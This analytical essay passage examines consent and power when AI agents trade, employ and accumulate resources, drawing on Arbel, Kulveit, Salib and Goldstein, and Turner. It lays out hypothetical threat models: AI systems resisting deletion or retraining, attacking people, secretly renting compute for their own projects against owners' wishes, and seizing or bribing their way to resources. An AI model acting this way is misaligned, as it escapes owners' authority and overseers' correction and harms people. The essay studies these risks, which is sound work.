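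The register also would not help people who never dealt with the agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that private bargaining protects people only when they can choose whom to deal with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle did not choose to deal with it. Other trades are a problem even though both parties are happy with them, as when a buyer and a seller of illegal goods both want the deal to be untraceable. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents that act in public to carry credentials, and require businesses to check them.

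A similar point to the one about accidents, fraud and crime can be made about control. When the agent becomes the town's main employer, landlords lose money if it leaves, and the mayor has reason to do what it asks. None of them agreed to this. But if everyone affected had a veto, any bakery could stop a rival from opening. It makes more sense to ask whether people outside the trade can limit or undo the agent's power, for example through a council that can regulate the agent without fearing that it will close the bakeries.

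An AI agent could also satisfy everyone except the people it is supposed to work for. If it quietly earns money online and rents computing power for a project of its own, the data centre has agreed to the rental and the neighbours may not mind, but the agent's owners haven't authorised any of this.

### What changes when the employer is an AI system?

Almost all theorists assume that only a person or a group can coerce, so we might doubt that an AI system can coerce Ruth. Arbel and colleagues count something as an agent if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes, whether or not it feels anything. Such an agent can have power over Ruth in Bowles and Gintis's sense, since it can change what she does by threatening to dismiss her. But it may not be able to coerce her on Garnett's view, which holds that coercion is bad because the victim serves someone else's will.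 If an AI system has no will, Ruth could serve only the will of the people behind it. And if nobody told it to make a particular demand, perhaps nobody coerces her, although she has the same reasons to obey.

Three differences between AI and human employers could matter more in practice. They are inferences from the theory of job rents and from what we know about software, not findings about real workplaces.

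AI systems may make supervision cheap. If an AI system catches every idle week instead of one in ten, and makes no more mistakes than Ruth's supervisor did, the rent she needs falls from about $200 to about $20, and the bakery's weekly cost of providing it falls from $2.20 to about 22 cents. But suppose the system also wrongly dismisses one good worker in ten each week. Ruth would then value the job much less, because she would probably lose it soon however well she worked. The bakery would have to pay her about $2.24 a week above her outside option, slightly more than the original $2.20. The saving therefore depends on accurate supervision, which an agent as forgetful as Luna could not provide.

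Ruth will not paint the manager's house for a rent of $20, but her employer can now enforce small demands that nobody could check before, such as limits on how long she rests between tasks. The employer has to pay her only enough to make up for how much each demand bothers her.

Copies of one system could also make a labour market look more competitive than it is. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether there are now eighteen agents or one. They think the law should look for a stable set of goals to count agents, because the same model can run in many places for many purposes.

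Now suppose that copies of one model do the hiring for fifteen of the twenty bakeries in Ruth's town, and that these bakeries have different owners. If the copies share their records, or simply judge the same facts in the same way, then when one of these bakeries dismisses a worker, the other fourteen will turn her down. Her job search would then take about eighty weeks instead of twenty, if her chance of finding work is proportional to the number of bakeries that will consider her. The American railroads needed a blacklist to shut out strikers after 1894, but the copies might not need to communicate at all. A register of companies would still show fifteen separate employers. To find out how many of them are independent, someone would have to test whether a refusal from one bakery predicts refusals from the others.

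Finally, an AI system does not need to eat. An owner who lives on her bakery's profits may have to settle a strike within weeks, while an AI system with money in the bank could wait much longer. In Guzmán and Munger's terms, this would widen the gap between the two sides' outside options. The difference is greatest for small businesses, since a large company can also outlast its workers. But an AI system needs computing power and electricity to run, so a worker who keeps its servers going may have more bargaining power over it than a baker does.

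### Losing influence one step at a time

In each of the four cases, a particular agent gains power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to take it. They argue that all three serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of the three can run without human work. An employer has to pay workers, who spend their wages on things that people want. A government has reason to educate its citizens and listen to them because it needs their taxes and cooperation.

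Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken this dependence. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that lets AI systems decide faster and more cheaply. Firms can copy an AI system far faster than they can train a person, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. If people expect a skill to become useless, they will stop learning it, which gives firms another reason to automate. Eventually wages would make up very little of the economy. People might still live well on investments or government payments, but they would have much less say over what the economy produces. At worst, AI-run firms could outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

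Kulveit and colleagues write about influence, so any conclusion about consent has to be inferred from their account. But the people involved could accept nearly every step. Suppose one bakery replaces its managers with an AI system and sells cheaper bread. Customers buy it to save a little money, the other bakeries copy the system to stay open, and the managers take severance pay. No customer could stop the change alone. The case is much like the contracts in Basu's argument, which benefit each worker who signs but harm all workers once most have signed.

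Workers may even welcome the early steps. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI systems take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, a decade of rising pay would not show that workers were safe, and their satisfaction with it would not be consent to what followed.

A good objection to treating control gained through trade as a loss of freedom is that markets constantly change people's lives without their consent. Nobody voted to end handloom weaving, and few people now think the weavers should have had a veto. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people with other work that the economy needed, whereas AI systems could take over nearly all mental work. They also think the loss of influence would be effectively irreversible, which matters for consent because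 people who disliked the result could no longer withdraw from it.

The argument is a forecast, and some of the evidence cited for it could also support the opposite conclusion. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, even as electricity and computers spread. This shows how much of the economy still depends on people, but also that new machines have not replaced the need for them so far.

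Arbel and colleagues respond to the fear that companies run by AI agents (A-corps) would speed up disempowerment. They argue that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that develop the technology. A-corps would at least hold their wealth openly, so governments could tax and redistribute it.

This is a fair answer to the view that banning A-corps would keep the economy under human control. It answers Kulveit and colleagues less well, because they also expect people to lose influence over governments. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' work much less, and the firms that pay those taxes can use their money to shape policy. Ruth may need her vote to get her share of A-corp profits at a time when the government has less reason to care how she votes.

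### Would economic rights give AI systems a reason to cooperate?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that some future AI systems should have rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. These systems would be at least as capable as people at most work and would pursue goals that people do not share. By default, the developer would own such a system and would want to delete or retrain it. The system would have reason to resist, and people would then have more reason to attack it first.

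A simple game illustrates the danger of conflict between people and AI systems. If they leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war.

A promise not to fight would not help, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts that would enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right makes AI systems better off only by making people worse off, so people would be tempted to revoke it, and the AI systems would know this.

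Ordinary contracts are different because both sides gain from them and a court can enforce each one. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for some computing power to use as it likes. If each such trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Both sides then have a reason to keep the peace and respect contracts.

Salib and Goldstein don't discount future trades in this calculation, though either side may value a trade next year less than a trade today. They say that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed before peace is worth more than attacking, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth about 3,000, which can't make up for the lost 5,000. The discount has to be below about 0.06% per trade.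 For someone who discounts the future by 5% a year, that means at least 83 trades a year. That is a modest number in a busy economy, but a system that cared mostly about the next few months might still prefer to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when peace is worth more, each side will still want to attack if it expects the other to.

The evidence offered for the model is about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of trade between countries find that it is associated with peace, though some find the opposite. Hirschman's work on Germany and its neighbours shows that trade can also give the stronger side leverage over the weaker one. None of these studies involved a trading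 partner that could copy itself or improve its own abilities.

#### Peace is not the same as consent

Salib and Goldstein note that if people could freely destroy AI systems, the offers people made to them "would resemble threats much more than bargains", so they want AI systems to be able to sue for damage. The same reasoning applies to offers that AI systems make to people. In another of their examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40% from fighting and should accept a peaceful share of 41%. But someone who takes 41% because she would otherwise face a war is choosing much as Ruth did when the robber showed his knife. The bargain may be best for everyone, and a court may enforce it, but that does not make it consensual.

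Their proposal would also let an AI system trade without anyone's authorisation. Luna acted for Andon Labs, and an A-corp would act for its owners, but a system with its own contract rights could rent computing power for its own purposes. People would then have to control such systems in other ways.

Salib and Goldstein suggest imposing duties on AI systems in return for the rights. The law could forbid them to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to spend money on weapons or political influence, and could require them to report how they use computing power. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much it helped the system become too powerful to govern, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone. The law would in effect treat some gains in power as dangerous even when every seller had willingly agreed.

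They would also deny AI systems a right to copy themselves without oversight. If a system could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, they think the rights might no longer give it a reason to cooperate.

#### Would people still have anything to sell?

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to offer long after AI systems become better than them at every task. In their example, a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because she would otherwise lose $500 in fees. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for better uses.

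They accept that this depends on what the system lacks. A system short of energy, which people also need to live, would do the work itself and might take the energy too. A system so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war, or so capable that it had no use for human work, would also have little reason to cooperate. Rights could then make things worse by helping a weaker system become that powerful or capable.

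Even while people can still find work, the example does not show that they could live on the pay. Alice will never pay Betty more than the $500 it would cost her to do the job herself. If chips became so cheap that an AI system could do the return for $2, nobody who could use the system would pay Betty more than $2. Salib and Goldstein reply that more capable systems would have more valuable things to do, so their time would become more expensive. That is plausible while chips are scarce, but firms will keep making more chips as long as doing so is profitable.

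Salib and Goldstein propose economic rights for AI systems to prevent a war. Those rights do not address the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, who describe people losing influence in a peaceful and growing economy. Both could be right, since AI systems might keep every contract they sign while the people they trade with have less and less to offer.

### A bought warehouse and a seized one

Someone who wanted to watch for dangerous gains in power might try to measure power directly. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, offer a formal measure, which they call POWER. They define it as an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

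POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's present situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. R represents a goal by assigning a reward to each situation. V* is the most reward an agent with that goal could collect from s onward, and E is the average over possible goals. The formula subtracts the reward for the present situation because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the score from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

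Suppose an agent acquires an empty warehouse that it can permanently turn into either a food store or a data centre. We do not know the agent's goal, so we give each outcome an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The better of the two rewards averages 2/3, so the agent's POWER is 2/3. An agent without the warehouse has only one possible outcome, so its POWER is 1/2.

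If the agent ends up with the same two options, it scores 2/3 whether it bought the warehouse from a willing owner or changed the locks while the owner was abroad, because the formula doesn't include how it reached s. We could add the history by treating "owns a bought warehouse" and "holds a seized warehouse" as different situations, but both would still score 2/3 if each led to two outcomes with random rewards.

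Usually, of course, a thief has fewer options than a buyer. If there is a 30% chance that the police will immediately remove the agent and leave it with only one possible future, its POWER after the seizure is

0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.62.

The score has fallen because the agent might lose the warehouse. If the agent bribed the police to stay away, the score would go back up to 2/3.

Turner and colleagues designed the measure for a different question, so this is not a mistake in it. They prove that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, the agent does best under most goals by keeping its options open. They conjecture that agents that care a great deal about the future would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power from others.

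Scoring the other people too would partly solve the problem. The owner who sold the building can use the money to buy another, while the owner who found the locks changed has neither money nor building. Scoring everyone would also help show how the agent's control affects people outside the trade. If this was the only cold store in the region, the farmers who used it may have lost options even if the sale was fair.

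The options an owner is left with do not show whether he consented. An owner who gives his warehouse to an AI agent can end up with the same options as one whose warehouse the agent seized. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need to know who owned the building, what he agreed to, what the agent told him, and what would have happened if he had refused. She would also need to know whether the agent had caused him to need the money, and whether the people it acts for had authorised the deal.
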